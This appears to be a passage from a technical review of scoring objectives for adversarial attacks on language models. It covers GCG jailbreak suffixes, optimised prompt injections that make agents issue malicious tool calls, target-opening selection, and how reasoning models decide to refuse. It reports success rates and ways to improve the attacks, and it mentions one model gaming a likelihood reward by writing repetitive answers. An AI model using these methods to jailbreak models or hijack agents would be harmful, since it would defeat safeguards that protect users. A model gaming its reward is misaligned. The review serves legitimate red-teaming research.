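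Openings affect harmless tasks in a similar way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of straightforward reasoning and reasoning that goes back to check earlier steps. Small, seemingly irrelevant changes to the first few tokens could switch a model from one style to the other, with large differences in performance.

But an answer that opens safely can still become harmful later. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and found that the model could continue with harmful content from there, even after a long stretch of refusing. Someone who controls only the model's input can't make this insertion directly.

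### Safety training since 2024

Recent papers still treat standard safety training as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026), citing Qi and colleagues, describes this training as affecting almost exclusively the first few output tokens.

*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state from before the answer began. The classifier could tell harmful requests from safe ones, but its accuracy fell to slightly above chance after the researchers forced a compliant opening. The information may still have been there in a different form. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful answers clearly, and more clearly as the answer grew longer. The answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

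Training can also affect tokens beyond the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, with some training answers that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. With five harmful tokens supplied at the start of its answer, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 3%. The GCG attack's success rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 66% to 19%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0 with its staged method and 3.3 with a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it responds. The effect of training is spread over the assessment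 and is strongest near the decision.

For models trained in these ways, the opening may not be the only hard part of the target. An improbable token in the middle of the answer could stop an attack just as well, and the average score could hide it too. A tester who checked only the first token would miss it.

Search methods have changed less. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) proposes a wider search for suffixes but still scores each suffix by the summed log-probability of an affirmative opening, averaged over the training requests.

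### Tool-call markers

In prompt injection, the unlikely token hidden by a good average is often the one that starts the tool call. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists this among the faults of its actor-critic score, because likely continuations can mask unlikely initial tokens, such as the markers that invoke a tool, and make the score misleadingly high. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them did not help in practice, as the 20-token example would suggest. The paper does not report how often the problem occurred.

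The marker matters because software has to distinguish tool calls from ordinary text. *ASA* (2026), a method for controlling when agents use tools, counts a call only if the output parses as a valid call, with the right structure and readable arguments. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini similarly did not count calls that the model only wrote out as text. An answer can therefore reproduce everything in the malicious call except the marker and have no effect.

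In a jailbreak, the target's opening is unlikely in large part because of safety training. With an agent, the marker that starts a call is unlikely for a simpler reason, which is that the user has asked for a summary and a summary begins with ordinary words. Once a call has begun, the rest can be easy to predict, because the agent has only a few functions to choose from and the planted text may already specify the call's contents. Suppose the marker has a probability of one in a million and the other 19 tokens of the call have 0.98 each. The mean score is −0.71, a geometric mean of 0.49 per token, although the agent will practically never make the call.

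Errors in later tokens also matter more in a tool call than in a conversation. In Google DeepMind's email tests, a different subject line did not matter, but one wrong character in the attacker's address would send the secret elsewhere, and a missing bracket could make the call unreadable. A likely marker is therefore necessary for this kind of attack but far from sufficient.

### Models that reason before they answer

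Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a target string that opens the answer no longer opens the output. Write r for the reasoning. The chance that the answer begins with y is then

Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model might produce. The tester can't compute all of these terms. Scoring y directly after the prompt measures a situation that may never arise, because the model normally starts by reasoning. Scoring y after one fixed piece of reasoning is possible, but a change to the adversarial text may also change the reasoning. A candidate could make the target very likely after reasoning that the model would hardly ever produce. The improbable part is then the reasoning, and it does not appear in the score at all.

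The point in the reasoning that settles the outcome varies, which makes it hard for a tester to target. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each piece. In all four open models they tested, answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall. They then selected prompts where the outcome clearly depended on the reasoning, and regenerated the output from successive points. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled whether the model would refuse. In one case, two openings had nearly the same meaning, but over 15 runs each, one led to almost full compliance and the other to refusal every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the outcome was settled more gradually.

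In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of the reasoning. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers). They also cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and sampled eight answers from that point. The answers mostly agreed, varying about as much as if 95% of them had had the same outcome. These results cover a broad pool of prompts, many of them presumably clear-cut, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues traced only prompts on which the model wavered. This may explain why the outcome for GPT-OSS-20B, which both teams tested, seems to be settled earlier in one study than in the other.

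The result also means that a search may have no equivalent of "Sure" to target. A classifier given only the model's first token did little better than chance. The predictive information was in the model's internal state, so making a particular first word of the reasoning more likely would not necessarily change the outcome.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In several models with weak safety training, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close it, just before the answer. Better-trained models, including versions of Phi and Qwen3, showed little or no drop. In models with this drop, a score that stopped at the end of the reasoning could badly underestimate the risk.

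In *UDora*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2025) adapt the target to the agent's reasoning. They argue that a fixed affirmative opening is a poor target for agents, because agents usually reason before they act and their style varies with the model and its instructions. Their method samples the agent's response and finds places where the name of the attacker's chosen tool or item would fit. It inserts the name there and optimises the adversarial text to make the name likely in those places. Then it samples a new response and repeats, so that the target changes as the reasoning does.

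To choose where to insert a name, *UDora* counts how many of the name's tokens, starting from the first, match what the agent wrote. It adds to this count the average probability of the matched tokens and the next one, then divides the sum by the length of the name plus one. If the first token does not match, the count is zero and only that token's probability enters the average, so likely later tokens cannot make up for an unlikely first one. This protection applies only to choosing the place, and the optimisation that follows still maximises the likelihood of the inserted names.

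On a benchmark of prompt injections against an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, the version of *UDora* that works towards one new insertion at a time succeeded 93% of the time. The version that optimises all insertions together succeeded 81% of the time, and GCG succeeded 77% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was not trained to reason at length, so the comparison does not show how well *UDora* works when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens.

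## How target length distorts sums and averages

For one fixed target string, the sum and the mean rank candidates in the same order. Length matters when a score compares different strings. For example, a tester may want to choose among several wordings of a malicious tool call before the search begins. The malicious-minus-refusal score also compares a long tool call with a short refusal. A search for one planted text that works in many conversations pools targets of different lengths, because each conversation's target contains a different secret.

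### Sums favour short strings, means favour padded ones

If a model gives every token of a target a probability of 0.8, a target of 8 tokens has a sum score of −1.79 and a probability of 0.168. A target of 30 tokens has a sum score of −6.69 and a probability of 0.0012. Each further token adds a logarithm that is zero at best, so the sum never rises as a string gets longer. The sum correctly reflects that the shorter target is about 135 times likelier, but it misleads a tester who uses it to measure how well the attack works, because the longer target may differ only by a subject line that the attacker doesn't care about.

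The preference for short targets partly reflects the real difficulty of producing long ones. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes an attack that made GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, output exact harmful strings. With 20 tokens of adversarial text, the attack succeeded on 97.9% of targets of 20 tokens or fewer. The success rate dropped steeply as targets approached and passed the length of the adversarial text. A further test reached 100%, at a mean cost of $0.41 per target, and the paper concludes that proportionally longer adversarial text can reliably produce longer targets.

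In the example with 0.8 per token, the mean is −0.22 at both lengths, so dividing by length removes the bias completely, but only because all the tokens are equally probable. If the opening token instead has a probability of 0.01 and every later token 0.99, the mean is −0.93 with 5 tokens and −0.12 with 40. The geometric mean probability per token rises from 0.39 to 0.88, while the probability of the whole string falls from 0.96% to 0.68%. An added token raises the mean whenever it is more probable than the geometric mean probability of the tokens before it, so a tester who chose targets by their mean would tend to pick strings with long, predictable endings, such as fixed formatting or a repeated phrase.

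Ordinary model output shows the same pattern. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that select worked solutions for training a model by their average log-probability under that model. Among 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems, these methods favoured those written in long steps. The first token of a step tends to be improbable, because the reasoning can branch there, and it lowers the average less when the step is long. Two of the paper's examples begin with "But again", and the first token is very unlikely in each. The 8-token example has a first-token log-probability of −6.69 and a mean of −2.15, while the 67-token example has a first-token log-probability of −5.48 and a mean of −0.41.

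Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. Leaving the first token of every step out of the mean produced better training data, which raised average benchmark scores by 6.3 points over the best earlier method. Keeping the first tokens but subtracting the estimated effect of their share of the text raised scores by 9.1 points. Leaving out first tokens would be a bad choice for an attack search, because the opening token often determines whether the attack works.

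Averaging can give long strings higher scores even when their first tokens are likely. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that models often began their answers with stock phrases, which made the first tokens unusually probable. Average log-probability still rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth.

Summing and averaging log-probabilities both distort a score that is the difference between a tool call and a refusal. Suppose the call has 20 tokens, the refusal has 5, and every token has probability 0.8. The difference of the sums is −3.35, which makes the refusal look far stronger because it is shorter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* names this bias towards shorter sequences as a drawback of summing. The difference of the means is zero, but averaging gives a change in the short refusal's total log-probability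 more weight than an equal change in the call's.

### Length penalties in machine translation

Translation software has to choose among outputs of different lengths, and it usually scores them by summed log-probability, which favors short outputs. Its developers encountered this bias long before anyone used these scores to search for attacks. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a Russian–English system that used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step. They widened the beam from 10 to 1,000. A wider beam finds higher-scoring outputs, but BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty.

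Murray and Chiang explain that when a model writes one word at a time, its first prediction sets the total score that any non-empty translation has to beat. In one of their examples, the log-probability of stopping at once, which gives an empty translation, is −10.1. The correct translation's total has already fallen below that by the third step. A narrow beam happens to avoid the problem because it discards the empty translation early.

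Beam search can miss the highest-scoring output, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds it. Their method abandons a partial translation once its summed log-probability drops below that of the best complete one, which is safe because adding tokens can never raise the sum. The model's most probable translation into German was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. When they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable remaining ones were still less than half the source's length.

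Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious fault in the models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model would behave this way if its training data contained a little noise. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. Each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a faulty output that appears one time in a trillion is far more likely than any one of them. The most probable output of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. For the same reason, a short refusal in standard wording can have a higher sum than every individual long answer, even if the model rarely refuses.

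Translation researchers tried several corrections. According to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), plain division by length was the most widely used, because it has no setting to tune. Google's developers began with it too, but replaced it with a formula that gave better translations. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the score of a translation Y of a source sentence X is

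score(Y) = log P(Y | X) / lp(Y), with lp(Y) = (5 + |Y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

where |Y| is the number of tokens, and a separate coverage term favours translations that deal with the whole source sentence. Setting α to 0 gives the plain sum, and larger values favour long outputs more. Murray and Chiang preferred a word reward, which adds a constant γ to the sum for every word. The table applies these rules to the two examples above, with γ at 0.223, the value that exactly offsets a token with a probability of 0.8.

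| Scoring rule | 8 tokens at 0.8 | 30 tokens at 0.8 | 0.01, then 4 tokens at 0.99 | 0.01, then 39 tokens at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | −1.79 | −6.69 | −4.65 | −5.00 |
| Google's formula, α = 0.2 | −1.53 | −4.70 | −4.19 | −3.34 |
| Google's formula, α = 0.6 | −1.12 | −2.32 | −3.42 | −1.49 |
| Mean | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.93 | −0.12 |
| Sum plus 0.223 per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.53 | 3.92 |

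The mean and the word reward score the two strings with evenly probable tokens alike, but they score the padded string far above the short one with the same weak opening. The sum ranks that second pair by true probability and penalises the 30-token string heavily. With α at 0.2, Google's formula still scores the shorter even string above the longer one, but it already scores the padded string above the short one with the same opening. Tuning cannot solve this because every rule in the table uses only the sum and the number of tokens, so none can distinguish a string with one nearly impossible token from one whose tokens are all moderately likely.

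The best setting also depends on the task and the other search settings. In Google's tests, raising α from 0 to 1 improved BLEU from 30.3 to 31.1 when the coverage term was off, but lowered it from 31.4 to 27.2 when that term was at its highest setting. Murray and Chiang's tuned word reward lay between 0.97 and 1.20 for French to English and between 0.35 and 0.48 for English to French, depending on beam width. Getting the length right also doesn't guarantee a good output. On a subset of their sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search with length normalisation produced translations of about the right length, but its BLEU of 36.4 was slightly below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam search without normalisation.

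A tester should therefore choose a scoring rule based on what the score is for. The sum gives the log-probability of an exact string, and the mean measures how predictable a text is per token. Neither was designed to estimate how often an attack succeeds. Translation researchers could tune their formulas against human translations, but a tester starting a search has almost no successful attacks to tune against.

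### Likelihood as a reward in reinforcement learning

Researchers have recently used the same sums and means as rewards in reinforcement learning. Their results depend heavily on whether the model being trained can change the length of the scored string.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, kept that string fixed. Their models wrote out reasoning and were rewarded according to how probable that reasoning made a reference answer from the training data. One version of the reward used the answer's summed log-probability, and another used the mean. The training method compares several pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, so dividing by the answer's length changes only how much each prompt counts.

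Training with the sum and training with the mean gave almost the same results. On a set of mathematics problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 43.3% correctly under greedy decoding with the sum and 43.7% with the mean. A Qwen model of the same size scored 56.8% with the sum and 56.1% with the mean. These figures average only two runs each, but the other three datasets show equally small gaps. Length did matter when Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded the probability itself instead of its logarithm. That reward worked for short answers but failed for long ones, because the probability of a long exact string is so close to zero that the reward hardly varies.

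In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used a reward that scored text the model wrote itself. They were training models to obey constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. When they rewarded only the constraints, models learned to satisfy them with answers that ignored the request. To counter this, they tried adding a bonus for answers to which a frozen copy of the original model assigned high probability given the request alone. The bonus was 0.1 times the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it applied only if the answer met at least one constraint.

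Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, learned to write long, repetitive answers, which are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while answer quality, which a judge model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The share of adjacent token pairs that were distinct dropped from 71% to 18%. The mean log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which added less than 0.03 to the reward, so even a weak incentive was enough to change the model's answers this way.

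Training on the constraints alone had already lowered the rating to 2.16, with answers averaging 152 tokens, so the bonus did not cause all of the loss in quality. Adding the likelihood bonus failed to restore quality and made the answers, which had been too short, far too long.

Yoon and colleagues' solution was to stop rewarding likelihood beyond a certain point. For each prompt, they set a range from the likelihood of the original model's answer with the constraints to the likelihood of its answer without them. An answer within the range earned a fixed bonus, and one above it earned no reward, even if it met the constraints. Quality then stayed at 4.01 and the average length at 550 tokens, though the model met fewer constraints than when it was rewarded only for meeting them. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and length rose to 780 tokens.

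If the bonus had used the sum, it would probably have favored shorter text instead. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves for a simplified case that a model rewarded with summed log-probability scores highest by stopping immediately, if stopping is at least as probable as any other next token. But a sum can also grow with length if it compares two models. *LaSeR* (2025) examined a reward that sums, over all tokens, the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the original model's. Across 32 attempts at one mathematics problem, longer attempts tended to score higher. These log ratios are positive on average for text that the trained model itself produces, whereas plain log-probabilities are never positive. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes averaging such log ratios over the length of each response to remove this bias toward length when training on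 pairs of better and worse answers.

An attack search with a fixed target resembles Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiment because it cannot lengthen the string it scores. A search that chooses or rewrites its target is closer to Yoon and colleagues' case. If it uses a mean score, it could appear to make progress by moving to longer and more predictable targets.

### Averaging over many prompts

A planted text that has to work in many conversations needs a single score across all of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, describes two ways to combine losses. A token mean averages over all tokens in a batch, which gives long responses more weight. A sequence mean averages within each response, then across responses, so each response counts equally. In a search with a fixed set of targets, the token count is the same for every candidate, so the token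 mean ranks candidates exactly as the total does, and only the sequence mean can change the ranking.

Suppose two conversations contain secrets of different lengths and so need tool calls of 20 and 40 tokens. One edit to the planted text raises the short call's sum score by 3, and another raises the long call's by 4. The second edit ranks higher by total, but the first ranks higher by sequence mean because it gains 0.15 per token in its call, against 0.10 for the other. Neither rule accounts for how likely the calls were to begin with. If the short call started with a probability of 0.03 and the long one with one in a million, the first edit would raise the short call to 0.6, and the second would raise the long call only to about 0.00005.

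In Google DeepMind's tests, each step of a search tried the planted text on a random batch of 25 to 50 conversations. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that random selection was important because it kept the text from fitting a narrow set of examples. However, the lengths of the secrets can also vary from batch to batch. If a search compares a new text's summed score on one batch with an old text's summed score on another, the scores may differ only because one batch contains longer secrets.

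Pooling requests causes problems even when all the targets are equally long. *Breadth Beats Depth* argues that an average over many harmful requests hides the hard ones. Once a classifier learns to label an example correctly, that example soon adds little to the loss. But a jailbreak's target string usually still has some loss after the attack works, so a search can keep lowering the average by improving its score on requests where it has already succeeded.

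Suppose suffix A has losses of 0.05 on three requests and 2.2 on a fourth, while suffix B has a loss of 0.65 on all four. A has the lower average loss, 0.59 against 0.65. Under greedy decoding, B is certain to produce all four target openings, since each has a probability above one half, while only three of A's are certain. With sampling, A produces the target opening 74% of the time on average and B only 52%, so the suffix with the lower average loss is the better one. Whether a pooled loss gives too little weight to the hard cases depends on how the model generates its answers and on whether the tester cares about the overall success rate or the number of requests broken.

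The method in *Breadth Beats Depth*, called BOSS, adds a tail-focused loss, which averages only the requests with the highest losses:

L_hard(z) = (1 / |H|) × Σ ℓ(x, z), summed over the requests x in H

Here ℓ(x, z) is the loss on request x with suffix z, and H is the worst-scoring half of the training requests. In the example, the tail-focused loss is 1.13 for A and 0.65 for B, so B ranks higher. BOSS still chooses individual edits by the ordinary average loss. It runs ten searches of 30 steps, picks four of the resulting suffixes, continues each for 50 steps, and then chooses one suffix from everything it has kept. Both times it selects suffixes, it first rules out those that bring too few requests below a fixed loss, then ranks the rest by a weighted combination of the average loss and the tail-focused loss.

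The experiments used 20 requests for the search and 200 for testing. Suffixes that GCG found on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 43.7% of the test requests on that model, and adding BOSS raised this to 78.7%. On seven other models, the average success rate rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. The search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes. BOSS also improved the success rates of two later GCG variants on the other models, from 52.7% to 69.3% and from 59.1% to 71.6%.

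Much of this gain could come from running several searches instead of one, but one comparison isolates the final choice. A version that used the new criteria to decide which suffixes to continue, but chose the final one by average loss, succeeded on 55.0% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, almost 24 points below the full method. Both versions built their pool of suffixes in the same way, so the gap is good evidence that the lowest average loss is a poor way to choose the final suffix. The comparison does not isolate the contribution of the tail-focused loss, because the full method also checks how many requests fall below the fixed loss. In further tests that searched on a different model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, GCG's average success rate on the other models rose from 43.1% to 63.4%. The paper labels the standard deviations for those tests as placeholders, so it is unclear how much the results varied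 between runs.

BOSS also inherits the sum's length bias, because the affirmative openings it scores differ in length. The "hard" half of the requests may therefore include some that are no harder to jailbreak but have longer targets.

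## Why one exact target string is a poor stand-in for success

Whether a search sums or averages log-probabilities, its score describes one string, while an attacker usually accepts many. The success rate of an adversarial text x is

p(success | x) = Σ p(success | y) × p(y | x), summed over every complete output y

If a program checks the output, p(success | y) is either 0 or 1. If the checker is a judge model whose verdicts vary, it can be anything in between. The sum score of a complete tool call covers only one term of the total probability of success, which adds up p(success | y) weighted by the probability of each output y.

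Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) write in *AdvPrefix* that an ideal jailbreak search would minimise the negative logarithm of the total probability of all harmful answers. They consider this loss impractical to compute.

### How the score can fall while the success rate rises

Take a harmless tool call that sets a ten-minute timer, `set_timer(minutes=10, label="tea")`. Suppose the software accepts single or double quotes and takes the two arguments in either order. Four strings then have the same effect, and a tester has picked the first as the target:

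| Form of the call | Probability under text A | Probability under text B |
|---|---|---|
| Double quotes, minutes first (the target) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Single quotes, minutes first | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Double quotes, label first | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Single quotes, label first | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Success rate | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Sum score of the target | −1.61 | −3.00 |

Text B sets the timer more than three times as often, but a search would keep text A.

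Ten independent choices of format, each between two equally likely forms, give 1,024 possible strings for the same call. Even if the agent is certain to make the call, each string has a probability of about 0.1% and a sum score of −6.93. An edit can also improve the score without making the call more frequent. If it only changes the agent's habit from single to double quotes, raising the probability of the target's double quote from 0.05 to 0.95, the score rises by 2.94.

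*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* calls this problem output fragility. Its actor-critic score heavily penalised differences in quotation marks or spacing that did not affect the attack. In the paper's formal description of the attacker's problem, an attacker with access to probabilities minimises the average of −log p(success) over many conversations. That objective avoids output fragility, which arises when the probability of one string replaces p(success).

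When the acceptable forms are few enough to list, a tester can score the whole set Y of them:

S_Y(x) = log Σ p(y | x), summed over the strings y in Y

For the timer, this gives −1.39 for text A and −0.22 for text B, which is the right order. The probabilities have to be added before taking the logarithm, because adding the log-probabilities would reward a text for making all four forms likely at once, although each output contains only one of them. The list also shouldn't include a string that begins another string on the list, because the shorter string's probability already includes the longer one's.

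### One string, several tokenisations

A model can generate even one exact string as several different token sequences. A tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, but the model could write "timer" as one token or as "tim" followed by "er", and the timer software would receive identical text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of alternative splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that standard models give each of them some probability, usually small. The string's full probability, which *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) calls the marginal, is the total over all splits. Teacher forcing on the standard split counts only that split, so it understates the string's full probability.

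The error from scoring only the standard tokenization is usually small. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling to estimate the full probability, summed over all tokenizations, for a range of models and datasets. In most cases the log-likelihood changed by no more than 0.5%, though the gap was larger for text with long, complex words. On a sum score of −10, a change of 0.5% is 0.05, while the choice of quotes and argument order moved the timer's score by 1.39. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that the standard tokenization was the most likely one and that its probability was very close to the full probability. The gap may be larger for an email address or a passport number, which look little like ordinary words, but formatting is normally the bigger concern for a tester.

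### When the model gives the target opening and the attack still fails

Jailbreak searches usually target an opening instead of a complete answer, which allows the opposite error. If y is now the opening, the success rate splits into two parts:

p(success | x) = p(y | x) × p(success | y, x) + p(success without y | x)

The search measures only p(y | x), the probability that an answer to prompt x begins with the target string y. It doesn't measure p(success | y, x), the share of those answers that succeed. Suppose an edit to the prompt raises the first from 0.3 to 0.9 but lowers the second from 0.6 to 0.1. The log-probability score improves by 1.10, but the share of all answers that begin with y and succeed falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

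*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) described models that gave the target opening and then refused. Wang and colleagues ran GCG on seven open models. A search for refusal phrases in the first few tokens counted 74.1% of attacks as successful, but GPT-4, judging the whole answer, accepted only 64.3%. The gap was widest for two small Gemma models from Google, at 23.5 points on average, and there was none for Llama-2-13B. Wang and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a suffix for drawing more of the model's attention. This raised the judged success rate to 70.6% and narrowed the Gemma gap to 15.5 points.

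Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 answers to GCG attacks by hand. They counted an answer as incomplete if it repeated the target opening and then stopped or added a disclaimer, and as unfaithful if it went off topic or treated the request as a joke or fiction. Attacks failed about 90% of the time on all four models. Llama-2-7B mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2-9B rarely did and usually gave the opening followed by an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Attacks with a lower final loss led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

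They then skipped the search and wrote the target opening into the model's answer themselves, a technique called prefilling. This brings the loss to zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG. A better optimiser would therefore not have solved the problem, at least with this opening and a judge that counts only full, serious answers as successes.

The adversarial text can also affect what the model writes after the opening. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them with 741 harmful instructions. Even when they prefilled an affirmative opening, which is all that GCG's loss rewards, most of the suffixes led to more harmful answers than a row of exclamation marks did, so these suffixes did more than produce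 the opening.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the answer. Almost all the attacks then failed. When the opening of the answer was prefilled, blocking the same route still made more than 60% of the successful attacks fail for most suffixes. These suffixes therefore change the probability of success given the opening, p(success | y, x), as well as the probability of the opening itself, p(y | x), so two suffixes with the same loss may differ greatly in how well they work. Most of this analysis used a model with only 2 billion parameters, though the team repeated some measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

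### Jailbreaks and tool calls

Jailbreaks may often succeed without producing the target string. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) attacked models available only through an online service, using a similar open model to guide the search. Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was harmful. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, the attack succeeded on 37 of 50 requests, but only 6 of those successes produced the target string. Some of the other successful answers differed from it by a contraction, such as "here's" for "here is". Others began with "Sure" and continued differently, or went straight to the requested content.

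Counting only exact matches to the target string can even make the less vulnerable of two models look more vulnerable. The same attack made Llama-2-7B repeat the target exactly on 36% of requests and give a harmful answer on 42%. An earlier version of GPT-3.5-Turbo repeated the target on 18% of requests and gave a harmful answer on 84%.

A malicious tool call can vary much less. In Google DeepMind's email tests, successful outputs could differ little except in format and subject line.

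*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* argues that a smooth objective, one that improves gradually as an attack gets closer to working, is harder to design for tool calls than for jailbreaks. Many different answers can count as a jailbreak, and a judge model can rate them from harmless to fully harmful, so a search can keep a candidate that produced a partly harmful answer. An agent either sends the secret or does not, and the team found such ratings useless for prompt injection. For one of their attacks, they used a reward computed from sampled outputs, the edit distance between the agent's output and a successful call. A call to the right function without the secret then scores better than an ordinary summary of the email.

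This argument applies mainly to scores based on finished outputs. The probability of success varies just as gradually for a tool call as for a jailbreak, because in both cases it is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable outputs. Having fewer acceptable outputs may help a tester who can see probabilities, since they are easier to list and a program can check each one. The start of a search is difficult because nearly every sampled output fails and the few terms in the sum are all tiny.

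### Targets that suit the model

The usual opening is an arbitrary choice, so researchers have tried to find better ones. The simplest change is to add a single space. Sitawarin and colleagues noticed that Llama-2-7B almost always began its answers with a space token, while the target in the original GCG code began with a word. The search therefore had to overcome this tendency before it could make progress on the request. Adding the space to the target raised GCG's success rate from 56% to 76% in 500 steps. A different loss function and some improvements to the search brought it to 80%. Success here meant reproducing the target string exactly, so the result shows that the new string was easier to elicit, but it doesn't show how much more often the answers were harmful.

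Zhu and colleagues choose an opening separately for each model and request. They generate candidate openings with models that have had their refusal training removed, and steer the wording towards what the attacked model would naturally write. They then prefill each candidate, sample 25 continuations, and measure q(y), the share that a judge accepts as full and faithful answers. They also measure how probable the candidate already is under the starting text x₀. The best opening has the highest value of

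20 × log q(y) + log p(y | x₀)

If the weight were 1 instead of 20, this would be the logarithm of q(y) × p(y | x₀), an estimate of how often the starting text leads to this opening and then to a successful answer. With a weight of 20, an opening that doubles the share of full answers can score higher even if it is a million times less likely at the start. The higher weight makes sense if a search can greatly raise the probability of an opening but has less influence over what follows. A second version selects four openings and minimises the negative logarithm of their combined probability, as in the timer example.

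The optimised text does not exist yet when the opening is chosen, so q(y) has to come from a simple handwritten prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that it nevertheless correlated with the success of the finished attacks. The table gives GCG's success rates on 50 requests, first when it searched for a 40-token suffix and then when it wrote the whole 40-token prompt:

| Model | Suffix, usual opening | Suffix, one selected opening | Suffix, four selected openings | Whole prompt, usual opening | Whole prompt, one selected opening |
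|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.1% | 38.6% | 37.5% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.4% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

The paper's best-known result, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, therefore comes from the easier task of writing the whole prompt. Most of the gain came from choosing one good opening, and using four made a clear difference only on Llama-3.1. Making the target easier was not enough by itself. Replacing "Sure, here is" with "Here is" on Llama-3 lowered the final loss, but the success rate stayed the same or rose only slightly.

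The same judge selected the openings and measured success, which could have inflated the results. But success rates on Llama-3 also rose sharply under three other judges, from 14.5–38.0% to 82.2–84.2%. Many attacks still fail, and 37% of the whole-prompt attacks on Gemma-2 ended in unfaithful answers. The method also requires sampling many answers before the search begins.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *NonTextual Target Attack*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including two newer ones, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. After 100 steps, selected openings succeeded on an average of 17.6% of requests, against 20.0% for ordinary GCG. With each method's default settings, selected openings averaged 77.4% against 36.8% for GCG, and 72% against 18% on Qwen3-8B. Under those settings, however, both searches stopped early when the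 answer contained no refusal phrase. Some of the gap may come from this rule, because it could end a GCG search at an answer that opened well but did not go on to fulfil the request.

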